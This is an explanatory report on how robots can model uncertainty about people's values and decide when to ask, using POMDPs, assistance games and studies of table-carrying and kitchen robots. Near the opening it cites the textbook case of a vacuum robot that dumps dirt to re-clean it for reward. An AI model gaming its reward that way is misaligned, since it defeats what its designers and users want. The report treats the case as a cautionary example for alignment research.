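# Modelling when a robot should ask people for feedback about their values

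## What the robot does not know, and what it can do about it

A robot that works for a person needs some representation of what that person wants. Its designers can specify some of this beforehand (bring the coffee, keep it in the cup), but rarely all of it. People differ, they often cannot list their own preferences when asked, and a sensible-looking instruction can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

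So the robot has to learn the rest while it works. It can watch the person, try something and be corrected, or ask. A question may settle the matter quickly, but it takes the person's attention, and a robot that asks about everything is of little use. Researchers in human–robot interaction and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) have therefore tried to treat asking like any other action, using probabilities and numerical values for what is at stake.

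The word "values" has a narrow sense in this work. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. Some researchers define it as coordinating the objective functions of person and machine, a definition the reviewers think probably goes back to the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. That is the definition used here. A person's preference about hot coffee near her laptop counts as a value, but her views on justice count only if somebody can write them as a score over outcomes.

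### Coffee past the laptop

A robot has to carry a cup of coffee across an office to a woman at her desk. The short route passes her open laptop, and the long route goes round the other side of the room. Some people would not mind the short route, while others would much rather wait than have a full cup pass their keyboard. The robot does not know whether she would mind, and puts the probability that she would at 0.3.

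| | She does not mind | She minds | Expected reward at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Long route | +6 | +6 | 6 |

This example illustrates nearly all the vocabulary of the field. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the positions of the robot, cup, laptop and person. An *action* is something the robot can do, here taking one route or the other. The *reward function* scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and θ (theta) is the part of that function the robot does not know. Here θ has two possible values, "minds" and "does not mind". The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over what it cannot observe. Since θ has only two possible values, the belief is for now a single number, 0.3.

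If the robot must act at once, it compares the routes' average points. The short route averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 and the long route always gives 6, so the robot takes the long route, even though it thinks the short one is probably better. If the robot assigns probability p to "minds", the short route averages 10 − 20p, which is more than 6 only when p is below 0.2. The robot's caution makes sense given what it knows, but seven times in ten the person gets 4 points fewer than they would with a better-informed robot.

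### Belief and the POMDP

The robot now picks up the cup and watches her for a moment. Suppose that a person who minds glances at her laptop with probability 0.6, and a person who does not mind does so with probability 0.1. The robot updates its belief with *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the old probability of each value of θ by the probability of the observation under that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. After a glance, the products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "minds" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "does not mind", so the belief in "minds" rises to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. If she does not glance, the products are 0.12 and 0.63, and the belief drops to 0.16. That is below the 0.2 threshold, so the robot should take the short route, which is now worth 6.8.

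The figures 0.6 and 0.1 are a small *response model*, the robot's assumed probability of each human reaction given θ and the situation. Both figures are invented, and any result calculated from them is only as reliable as they are.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is the standard model for acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) defines it by seven components: the states, the agent's actions, the observations it may receive, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each state is to produce each observation, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For the coffee robot, θ is the hidden part of the state, and the glance is an observation.

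A solution to a POMDP is a *conditional plan*, which specifies an action to take now and a plan to follow after each possible observation. "Lift the cup and watch; if she glances, go long; if not, go short" is such a plan. Its value depends on the true state. If she minds, the plan yields 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−10) = −0.4 on average; if she does not, it yields 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. This list of values, one per state, is called an α-vector. Weighted by the robot's belief, the plan is worth 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 9.6 = 6.6, compared with 6 for setting off immediately. These figures leave out discounting and any penalty for pausing. An exact method called value iteration extends this calculation to longer problems. It works backwards from the last step and keeps every plan that could turn out best.

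The robot watches because watching leads to better coffee delivery, so it needs no separate drive to gather information. The extra 0.6 is this observation's *value of information*. If pausing to watch would lose more than 0.6, the robot should skip it.

### The person as a second player

So far, we have treated the person as part of the robot's environment. She glances with fixed probabilities, whatever the robot is about to do. Malik and colleagues use a cooking example to show when this treatment fails. A person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and a robot helps prepare the ingredients without knowing which meal she wants. If she chooses each ingredient based only on her recipe and what is already on the counter, the robot can still treat her as part of its environment and faces an ordinary POMDP. Once she also considers what the robot will infer from her choices, her behaviour both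 depends on the robot's belief and shapes it, so the two are playing a game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined this game as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique in which the robot only watches and infers a reward function from the behaviour it observes. The game is now more commonly called an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea back to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" decision processes, which modelled the person as part of the environment.

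An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of a set S of world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities for the next state given both players' actions, a set Θ of possible values of θ, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a starting distribution P₀ over states and values of θ, and the discount factor γ. The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. In some later versions, the players take turns. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

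In the coffee example, the 0.3 comes from P₀, and the scores in the table are the payoffs of both players. The robot's objective is her reward throughout. Learning that she likes coffee improves the robot's estimate of that reward, but does not make the robot like coffee itself.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. Cooperative games in which each player has private information belong to a class called decentralised POMDPs, where each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier to solve, because the only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start.

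Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and gives the human a rule such as "if you mind, do this; if you do not, do that". The human applies the rule to her private θ. The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. For any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP also solves the game.

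It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The coffee robot can forget the history of glances and remarks and keep one number, its current belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the human's best strategy also depends on this belief, because the belief affects what the robot does. At a belief of 0.3, the robot will take the long route unless told otherwise, so a person who minds can stay silent, while a person who doesn't mind can gain 4 points by speaking up ("go ahead, it's fine"). At a belief of 0.1, the robot will take the short route unless told otherwise, so the person who minds has a reason to speak up and the person who doesn't can stay silent.

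### What the proof leaves unsolved

If the human has h possible actions, the robot has r, and θ has k possible values, Malik and colleagues count hᵏ × r rules that the coordinator could choose at each step. With three actions each, that is 27 rules for two values of θ and 177,147 for ten. Each rule is an action in the coordinator's POMDP, and exact POMDP algorithms scale badly with the number of actions.

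Malik and colleagues removed most of this computation. While planning, their algorithm already has the robot's intended reply to each thing the human might do. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can compute her best action directly instead of trying every rule. This leaves r choices per step, and the resulting plan is still optimal. The same change means the planner doesn't have to assume she is perfectly rational, as long as her choices depend in a known way on how good each action is for her. Earlier studies of assistance games had around ten possible values of θ or fewer, but the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰, which is far too many for an exact solution.

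Another difficulty is that the coordinator can issue any rule, including one that makes asking unnecessary. Before the coffee run, it could decree that a person who minds puts down her pen and a person who does not keeps writing. The robot would then learn θ by watching her and would never need to ask. Real people and robots have no chance to agree on such rules beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal pair is the best that two players could do with perfect coordination, and that programming both of them to follow it is infeasible in reality. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on how well the two can do, but it does not supply the realistic estimate of a stranger's behaviour that a robot needs when deciding whether to ask about her laptop.

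### Why good play includes teaching and asking

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human demonstrates the task as well as she can, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed with an example about office supplies that this can be the wrong thing to do. A person likes paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

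Say θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Her best demonstration in isolation is two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples infers that she prefers them and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Counting her items and the robot's, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a person demonstrating in isolation would do so only at exactly 0.5.

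They also ran a simulation in which an algorithm, standing in for a person, steers a robot around a grid, and the robot must then collect reward by itself. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations designed to instruct left the robot with less regret (the reward it misses by not knowing θ) than expert demonstrations did. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while the instructive path also visits the other good spot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, raises the concern that a real person may find it easier to do the task nearly as well as she can than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires her to think about how the robot learns.

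The same logic applies when the robot asks, and the definition needs no special provision for it. A question such as "do you mind if I pass your laptop?" is one of the robot's possible actions, a *communicative action*, which leaves the cup where it is and changes what the person does next. Her answer is one of her possible actions. Because the players share a reward, the robot gains from asking whenever the answer improves its later choices by more than the penalty for asking, so nobody has to program in a separate incentive to learn. But the modeller does have to include the question among the robot's actions and set that penalty. In both of the worked cases above, the person teaches and the robot asks nothing, so the evidence for asking is thinner than the evidence for teaching. If the survey is right that optimal teaching is hard on people, that is some reason to want robots that ask,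 since the robot then finds the informative moment instead of leaving that to the person.

### Values, activities and abilities

A robot in an office can be unsure of much besides θ. It may not know what the person is doing or intends at that moment, such as whether she is about to stand up and walk into its path, or which cup she means by "the green one" when there are two green cups on the shelf. *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (Mavridis, 2014) gives a dialogue like the second example, in which the robot points at two candidate objects and asks which one the person means. The robot may also be unsure of its own ability, such as whether its arm can keep a full cup level round a tight corner.

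All of these can go into the hidden part of a POMDP's state, so a method built for one often works for another, but they call for different questions. An answer about θ stays useful because the definition of the assistance game holds θ fixed. If she does not mind today's coffee passing the laptop, the robot can use that tomorrow, at least to the extent that her values really are fixed. An answer about whether she is about to stand up is out of date within seconds. She may know less about the robot's arm than the robot does, and a practice run with a cup of water would be more useful than her opinion.

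One reply can also be evidence about several unknowns. If the robot asks "shall I come this way?" and she says no, she may be worried about her laptop or she may be about to get up. A robot with only θ in its hidden state will attribute the "no" entirely to the laptop and take the longer route for weeks. This report is about uncertainty over what people value, and it includes work on activities and abilities for the methods that can be applied to that problem.

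### To ask or to sense

One of those borrowed ideas is the decision to ask in the first place. *To ask or to sense?* (Mavridis and Dong, 2012) describes an early planner for making it. The robot was Ripley, an arm with cameras on its gripper, built to talk with people about the objects in front of it. When Ripley lacked a piece of information, the planner chose whether to ask the person or use the robot's own sensors.

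Planning speech and physical action together was unusual. Thompson (2007), in *Situated Conversational Agents*, had proposed a POMDP for an agent that talks with people while working with them on a physical task, because such an agent must interleave planning, action and observation in surroundings it can only partly see. But when Mavridis reviewed the field in 2014, he found plenty of research on planning movement and on planning dialogue, and almost none that combined them. He thought the separation made little sense because a robot can often achieve the same goal by speaking or by moving. For example, a robot that is too warm can ask someone to open the window or open it itself. The one exception he named was a system that chose between asking questions and active sensing on a real conversational robot, which he called early and quite task-specific.

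The coffee robot's choice differs from Ripley's in that a camera can show where the laptop is and whether its lid is open, but not whether the owner minds. To sense values, the robot has to watch the person, and what it can conclude from a glance depends on figures like the 0.6 and 0.1 above, which someone has to supply.

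## Put movement, speech and signals into one model

So far, the coffee robot can take either route, or hold the cup and watch. Letting it speak changes nearly every part of its POMDP. The actions must now include its possible messages, and the hidden state must include anything about the person that a message might reveal or alter. The transition probabilities must cover what happens after each message (the cup stays where it is, but a second passes and she may now know the robot's plan), and the observation probabilities must cover her replies, including no reply. Each message also needs a penalty in the same points as the task.

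*HARPS* (2021), a planner for a robot that hunts for a target with a person's help, is a small example that includes most of these pieces. Its actions combine movements with queries to the person. Its observations combine the robot's own detections with the person's response, which can be "Yes", "No" or "Null" (no answer). The reward function gives a positive reward for capturing the target and a small penalty for each query.

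The contents of the hidden state depend on what the person and robot are communicating about. In *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), the hidden state is the task a person is trying to convey to the robot. The robot uses words, gestures and body positions to narrow down what the task could be. Doing nothing is also an option at every half-second step, so the robot stays still only when its planner chooses that action.

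### What each action changes

Here are four things the coffee robot could do, sorted by where their effects go.

| The coffee robot | The world | The person's mental state | The robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the short route | The cup moves | She may guess the plan | Changes if she reacts |
| says "I'm coming past your laptop" | No change | She knows the plan | Changes if she objects, and also if she doesn't |
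| asks "Do you mind if I pass your laptop?" | No change | She knows the robot is unsure | Changes with her answer |
| says "Please close your laptop" | Changes only if she does it | She has a request to consider | Changes when she complies or refuses |

The world and the person's mental state are parts of the POMDP's state, so actions change them through the transition probabilities. The robot's belief, in the last column, instead changes through Bayes' rule when the robot receives an observation. A question therefore doesn't change the robot's belief until the person answers or their silence is informative, so a modeller who wants questions to be useful has to specify the observation probabilities carefully.

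Modelling messages that inform is mostly a matter of modelling the person's mental state. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) does this in a simple way. The robot may tell a person a fact if it believes the fact and models her as believing something different. The planner then replaces her modelled belief with the robot's. This assumes that she hears and believes every message, and both assumptions matter.

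The same action can also both change the world and communicate. *First the action has to be perceived for communication to take place* (Sabu, Renoux and colleagues, 2025) describes an assembly robot that finds a defective part and moves it to a spot that robot and worker have already agreed on. This changes where the part is and lets the worker know that it is defective. A coffee robot that edges slowly towards the laptop and watches her face is doing something similar. A planner can find that option only if its model includes both movement and signalling.

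*GOMA* (2024) makes the same distinction between actions, which change the physical state, and speech, which changes the mental states of the person and the robot. It presents joint planning of the two as a gap in earlier work on robots that model people's minds. That seems to understate the earlier work, since two systems from 2018 and 2020 had already planned actions and speech jointly and been tested with people.

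### A table, a door and two hidden numbers

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner for a robot that helps a person carry a table out of a room. They have to rotate the table first. The robot's forward-facing camera can see the exit only if the robot ends up facing the door, but a person who knows nothing about the camera may well prefer the opposite orientation. If the two try to rotate the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

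The robot can give in, keep pushing, or say something. The best choice depends on the person, whom the model represents with two numbers. *Adaptability*, α, is the probability that she switches to the robot's direction after the two have pushed against each other. *Compliance*, c, is the probability that she switches after a verbal command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Nikolaidis and colleagues used separate numbers because people may respond differently to a push than to a command.

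The robot can see the table but not α or c. A *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, is a POMDP that splits the state into a visible part and a hidden part, so that the robot only needs a belief about the hidden one. Here the visible part holds the progress of the task, the directions that each partner has recently chosen, and a flag B that is 1 if the robot's last action was a command. The hidden part holds α and c, each of which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, giving 25 combinations to track.

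The flag B determines whether the robot uses the next observation to update its beliefs about c or α. If B is 1 and the person switches, the robot multiplies its probability for each value of c by c. If she insists on her own direction, it multiplies by 1 − c. Then it rescales the probabilities, as with the glance at the laptop. If B is 0, it does the same with α.

Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.2 on each value of c, gives one command, and she ignores it. Multiplying by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then rescaling, gives new probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Her expected compliance drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the robot's beliefs about c and α were initially independent, its belief about α does not change, because she has only shown how she responds to a command.

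Whether the robot should tell her again depends on how likely she is to comply. In their simulations, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the team 20 points for the better orientation and 15 for the worse one, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Giving in now earns 15 points. If c is the robot's estimate of the probability that she will comply, giving one more command, then giving in if it fails, earns an expected 0.9 × (20c + 15(1 − c)) points, or 13.5 + 4.5c. This is more than 15 when c is above one third, so the robot should speak if c is 0.5 and give in if it is 0.25. This is a simplification, because the real planner looks further ahead and can also push, but in one of their simulated runs the robot similarly gives in after the person resists a push and ignores a command.

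### Telling people what to do, and telling them why

The robot in this study could also say something about itself, such as "I think I know the best way of doing the task". Nikolaidis and colleagues call this a *state-conveying action*. In the model, it can change α and c, making the person more willing to go along later, whereas a command only requests a particular movement and leaves her compliance unchanged. The robot therefore has to shift its belief by the probability that the sentence changed her adaptability from one level to another before it applies Bayes' rule to what she does.

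They estimated these numbers from people's behaviour. To estimate the starting belief, they counted how often each participant switched after a disagreement or after a command, and found that most followed a command immediately. To estimate the effect of the sentence, they had participants do the task first with a silent robot and then with one that opened with "I think I know the best way". Most became fully adaptable in the second round, though some stayed stubborn. But participants had already practised the task in the first round, which may explain part of the change.

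In the main experiment, participants worked with the robot online, clicking buttons to rotate the table and watching videos of the result. The instructions mentioned that the table was already slightly turned, which made the worse orientation look closer and nudged people towards it. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people and kept 151, after removing those who preferred the robot's orientation from the start, failed an attention check or left data incomplete. Each participant worked with one of three robots: one that only pushed, one that could also give commands, and one that could also say that it thought it knew best.

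| Robot | Participants who switched to its orientation |
|---|---|
| Pushes only | 60% |
| Can also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Can also give commands | 100% |

Commands beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin, but the 19-point difference between the other two conditions was not significant. Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. An equivalence test showed that ratings for the commanding robot and the silent one were equivalent within half a point, but it did not establish this for the robot that claimed to know best.

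The comments suggest that this was because people who had heard a command tended to find reasons for it ("it wanted to see the doorway"), while those who had heard the robot's claim about itself doubted it. One of them wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". Nikolaidis and colleagues suspected that the hesitant wording was the problem, so they tried "I know the best way of doing the task" on new participants. With this wording, 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and people still questioned whether the claim was true.

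Having the robot give a reason helped. Nikolaidis and colleagues had only suggested this in a 2017 version of the paper. In the 2018 version, the robot said "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera", and 94% of participants switched, significantly more than the 79% in the original group. Trust also appeared to rise, but not significantly. Both follow-ups reused the original group for comparison, so the two groups in each comparison did not come from a single random draw.

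The planner assumed that saying "I think I know the best way" makes people more adaptable, with probabilities estimated from data. The effect was weaker when tested against a proper control group, and people had no way to check the claim. This gives modellers reason to be cautious about that entry in the table of effects. It is safer for a model to assume that a person knows the plan after each announcement than to assume that she agrees with it.

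### Juice, sandwiches and 31 million states

Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner handled one type of utterance at a time, either commands or statements about the robot. Unhelkar, Li and Shah built CommPlan (*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, 2020), which chooses among three types during the task. The robot can *inform* the person of its own intention ("I am going to location 3"), *ask* about hers ("Where are you going?") or *command* her ("Please make the next sandwich at location 1"). It also answers her questions, but the planner doesn't decide whether to answer, because Unhelkar and colleagues assume that answering promptly is always best.

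The task is to make four meals, each with a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person fetches ingredients from a pantry, assembles each sandwich at one of two stations and wraps it at one of two others. The robot arm fills cups that stand at the same four stations, so the person and the arm keep getting in each other's way. If the arm comes within 10 centimetres of the person, it freezes until she moves away.

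Before any of this can run, a developer has to supply five modules:

- a model of the task, with its states, actions, transitions and rewards. This one has 39,816 states, and the team loses points for every time step until the meals are ready and for any collision.
- the list of messages, together with what each one refers to. The robot had six, and numbered labels on the stations meant that both sides knew what "location 3" was.
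- the cost of communication.
- a model of how the person chooses her actions, given where she is and which station she is heading for.
- a model of how she replies.

For the fourth module, Unhelkar and colleagues recorded three people making meals without talking and trained a model on twelve of the recordings. They then wrote in by hand their guesses about how messages would change the behaviour. Recording people with a talking robot would have required a policy for when it talks, which is what they were trying to work out, and a bad policy could have put people off. Compliance now depends on the situation instead of being one fixed number per person. A command to make a sandwich can only work while the person is at the pantry with the ingredients to hand, and telling her where the robot is going makes her less likely to choose the same destination.

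The fifth module is specified entirely by hand. The person answers a question with probability 0.9, the robot's speech recogniser outputs a true answer with probability 0.9 when she does, and she volunteers her destination with probability 0.01.

### The price of interrupting

The cost module is worth a closer look, because every robot that asks questions needs something like it. One message now and then is a small nuisance, while several in quick succession are a large one. Unhelkar and colleagues capture this with

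cost = ρₐ × exp[(1 − t/h) × log ρ_b]

where t is the time since the robot's last message, h is the length of the interval during which another message counts as an interruption, ρₐ is the minimum cost and ρ_b the maximum. Once the interval is over, the cost stays at the minimum. For the kitchen they set ρₐ = 1, ρ_b = 15 and h = 3 seconds.

| Seconds since the last message | Cost of another message |
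|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 or more | 1 |

Two messages a second apart thus cost 1 + 6.1 = 7.1, and waiting two more seconds lowers the cost to 2. At t = 0 the formula gives ρₐ × ρ_b, which equals the intended maximum only because the minimum here is 1. Reusing the formula with a minimum of 2 and the same ρ_b would produce a cost of 30.

The numbers 1 and 15 also mean nothing by themselves, because Unhelkar and colleagues chose them relative to the rewards in the kitchen. In the coffee example, where the best outcome is worth 10, a penalty of 15 would rule out any immediate follow-up question.

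Because the penalty for sending a message depends on the time since the last one, the state has to include that time. It also has to include the last message itself and any intention the robot has announced, since the model penalizes announcing one thing and doing another. With these additions and the hidden variable, which is the station the person is heading for, the task grows from 39,816 states to about 31 million.

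Nobody solves a POMDP of that size exactly, and CommPlan had 0.3 seconds per decision. Nikolaidis and colleagues had computed an approximate policy in advance and looked up actions from it. CommPlan instead plans as it goes, using a variant of the DESPOT algorithm. At every step, the robot uses its observations to update its belief about where the person is heading, searches ahead from that belief, and picks one of 13 actions, some of which are messages.

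### Talking at the right moment

Unhelkar and colleagues compared CommPlan with two other robots. One never spoke, and the other could send the same messages as CommPlan but followed sensible-looking rules written by a developer. The rule-based robot asked where the person was going when it gave every destination a probability below 0.35, announced each new activity, gave a command when the person was at the pantry and it predicted a clash, and stayed silent during the interruption interval. Fifteen people recruited at MIT did the task twice with each robot, in random order, using toy ingredients and candy in place of juice.

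| Robot | Messages | Time (seconds) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 95.4 ± 4.0 | −292.2 ± 24.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 4.4 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 3.8 | −312.2 ± 19.5 |
| CommPlan | 5.4 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 2.8 | −236.4 ± 11.2 |

CommPlan's reward was significantly higher than either alternative's. These figures include only the task reward, but subtracting the minimum penalty for its messages would lower CommPlan's by only 5.4 points. Task times were also shorter with CommPlan, though not significantly. Participants did not rate the robots differently on questionnaires, possibly because they couldn't notice a seven-second difference.

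The robot with rules, in the middle row, spoke almost as often as CommPlan and did worse, on average, than the robot that said nothing. In a video of one trial, CommPlan opens by asking the person to make her next sandwich at location 2, because it predicts a clash otherwise, and doesn't repeat the request once she has gone there. Later in the same video, though, it announces one of its intentions twice. The experiment involved fifteen people and one kitchen, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but it provides decent evidence that the timing of a robot's speech can matter more than the ability to speak.

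Unhelkar and colleagues also report that setting the costs got harder as they gave the robot more to say, and that they used the same reply probabilities for everyone because it was convenient. They found the task model easy to write because everybody knows what four finished meals look like.

### When the reward itself is hidden

Unlike the coffee robot, both of these robots know the team's objective. The table-carrying robot is unsure how stubborn its partner is, and the kitchen robot is unsure where its partner is heading, but each can look up the reward for any outcome. If θ is unknown, several parts of the model have to change.

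θ becomes part of the hidden state, and the planner averages rewards over its belief, as it did for the two coffee routes. The robot must not observe the reward. If it could read off −10 when the cup passed the keyboard, it would know θ at once, but nothing in an office displays that number. All its evidence about θ has to come from her behaviour, so her behaviour in the model has to depend on θ. This is why *AssistanceZero* defines the human's policy as a distribution over actions given the state and θ. In CommPlan's model, the person's behaviour depends on a destination instead of θ.

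The table-carrying task is designed so that the person's preference for the worse orientation is a mistake, and a command that gets her to abandon it is a success. But in the coffee run her preference defines success, so a robot that talks her out of objecting raises its compliance rate and learns little about what she wants.

Suppose the robot announces "I'll come past your laptop, OK?" and she says "OK". People who don't mind always say that, but suppose people who do mind also say it 80% of the time, because they tend to go along with what a robot proposes. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "minds" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "doesn't mind", so the belief in "minds" only falls from 0.3 to 0.26. That is still above the 0.2 threshold, so the robot should take the long route despite her "OK". A robot with no compliance in its model would have treated the "OK" as proof that she doesn't mind.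 If all participants follow commands, as they did in the table experiment, then following one is no evidence about θ.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a distinctive feature of assistance games, the shared-reward games in which only the human knows θ. How the robot updates its belief depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done under other values of θ, as well as on the action it saw. In practice, a model for learning values by talking needs both θ and something like c in its hidden state, and it needs observations that distinguish them. A neutral question helps distinguish them better than a proposal does, to the extent that it puts less pressure on her to agree.

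θ may also include how much a person minds being asked, since the robot doesn't know this preference either. CommPlan applies the same penalty for an interruption to every participant, but only some people would rather answer five questions than wait ten extra seconds for their coffee.

Some preferences also don't fit into a reward function. θ can be quite rich. In a programming example from *AssistanceZero*, it is a set of tests that the finished code should pass. But *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) cites a proof that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function of the usual kind, which scores each step from the current state and action. The paper uses this to argue for richer questions. It also describes an earlier POMDP for asking people about possible subgoals, and criticizes it for assuming that the person fully sees how the robot represents the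 task. The woman at the desk doesn't see this, and she may say "go ahead" because she assumes that the cup has a lid.

### A shortcut that never asks

Planning with a hidden θ takes a lot of computation, and a popular way to reduce it is the *QMDP approximation*. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses it for an assistant that infers a person's goal from her instructions and movements. For each goal she might have, the assistant scores every action as if that goal were certain. It then picks the action with the best average score, weighting each goal by how probable it believes that goal to be.

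This calculation works well for an assistant that learns from what the person does anyway, but it fails for a robot that is supposed to ask. It treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next action, whatever that action is. For the coffee robot, going now is worth at most 6. Asking appears to be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, minus the penalty for asking, because the robot will supposedly know θ afterwards. For the same reason, standing still for a second appears to be worth 8.8, minus the penalty for a second's delay. The delay has the smaller penalty, so the robot stands still. A second later it has learned nothing, so it repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

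A planner can fail to select the best question even when the modeller has included it in the action list. To avoid this, the planner has to follow each possible answer at least one step ahead and compare what the robot would know then with what it would know if it had kept quiet.

### One planner, or a talker and a mover

The alternative is to keep speech out of the movement planner. Many robots use separate software for dialogue and for physical goals, with good reason. Each part is smaller, with fewer than 31 million states, and different people can build and test them.

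In *Merging Representation and Management of Physical and Spoken Action*, Threlkeld and Scheutz (2019) explain why they wanted to stop handling speech and movement separately. DIARC, the robot software architecture they work on, had a dialogue manager and a goal manager. The dialogue manager was mostly a user interface for the rest of the system, and because the two managers stored information in different forms, each had trouble using the other's information. They propose representing speech and movement in one format, in which every action has conditions that must hold before the robot may do it.

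In one example, a robot grades papers and reads the scores aloud to a professor. A student comes in, and the professor tells the robot not to say scores while students are present. In the merged system, "no student present" becomes a condition on the speaking action, so the robot keeps grading silently. Merging the systems also makes failures easier to explain. If the robot will not walk because the floor ahead is unsafe, the part that talks has access to the reason.

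Threlkeld and Scheutz describe early work and report no evaluation. Their approach lets speech and movement share facts and rules, but unlike CommPlan, it has no probabilities or numerical penalties, so a robot can't use it to work out whether a question is worth an interruption.

The best available evidence on that comes from the middle row of the kitchen experiment, where the robot with hand-written rules in effect had separate systems for talking and moving. Its movement planner was CommPlan's own with the messages taken out, and it kept no record of what the robot had said. This robot did worse than the one with the joint planner and no better than a robot that said nothing. Better rules might have improved its results, so the experiment doesn't settle the general question.

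In CommPlan, the robot either moves or speaks at each step. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga and colleagues, 2020) lets a robot do both at once, which is more natural for a machine that can speak while it moves. In the paper's simulation, a robot patrols a corridor, checks whether an alarm is red or green, and reports to a human operator who can't see the alarm. At each step it picks one of three physical actions (left, right, look) and one of three things to transmit ("red", "green" or nothing).

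The robot also picks one of three commitments. It keeps one belief about the alarm and another about what the operator thinks the alarm is. When it commits to "red", it earns 10 points if the alarm is red and the operator thinks so too, and loses points otherwise. The designer sets this penalty by choosing how sure the robot should be before it commits. If the threshold for each belief is 0.8, the chance that both are right at the threshold is 0.64, so a penalty of 10 × 0.64/0.36, or about 17.8, makes the expected gain from committing zero. To earn these points, the robot has to look at the alarm and keep the operator up to date, but it gains nothing from sending needless messages. The scheme failed with the threshold at 0.6. Because the alarm is red most of the time, the robot reported "red" once and never looked.

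For one alarm with two colours, three choices of three options make 27 combined actions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of things to report. Renoux and colleagues call their model intractable for large problems. They consider letting the planner decide only *whether* to communicate and leaving *what* to a separate step, which would partly return to using two managers. They also found it hard to specify the probabilities of human messages, so their robot can report to the operator but can't ask questions or take in anything the operator says.

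A similar compromise seems sensible for a robot that asks about values. The joint planner should decide whether to interrupt someone, because that decision depends on the cup, the route and the time. A separate component can choose the exact wording of the question, which mostly doesn't depend on those things, as long as the planner has a record of what the robot has said.

### Whether she heard it

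Sabu and colleagues argue that a communicative action works only if the person perceives it, and that the robot therefore needs a belief about whether she did. Someone wearing headphones, for example, may not hear the robot speak. Earlier planners allowed for people missing a message, but in one that the paper discusses, the robot always knew when this had happened.

Real robots often don't know whether a person has heard their message. If the robot wrongly believes she missed it, it repeats everything and annoys her. If it wrongly believes she heard, it carries on as though she had agreed, or waits for an action she doesn't know is expected. Sabu and colleagues offer this as a first sketch, without a formal model or an experiment. In their factory example, a robot in a noisy workshop should move the defective part to the agreed spot instead of announcing it, or put a message on a monitor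 when the worker turns towards it.

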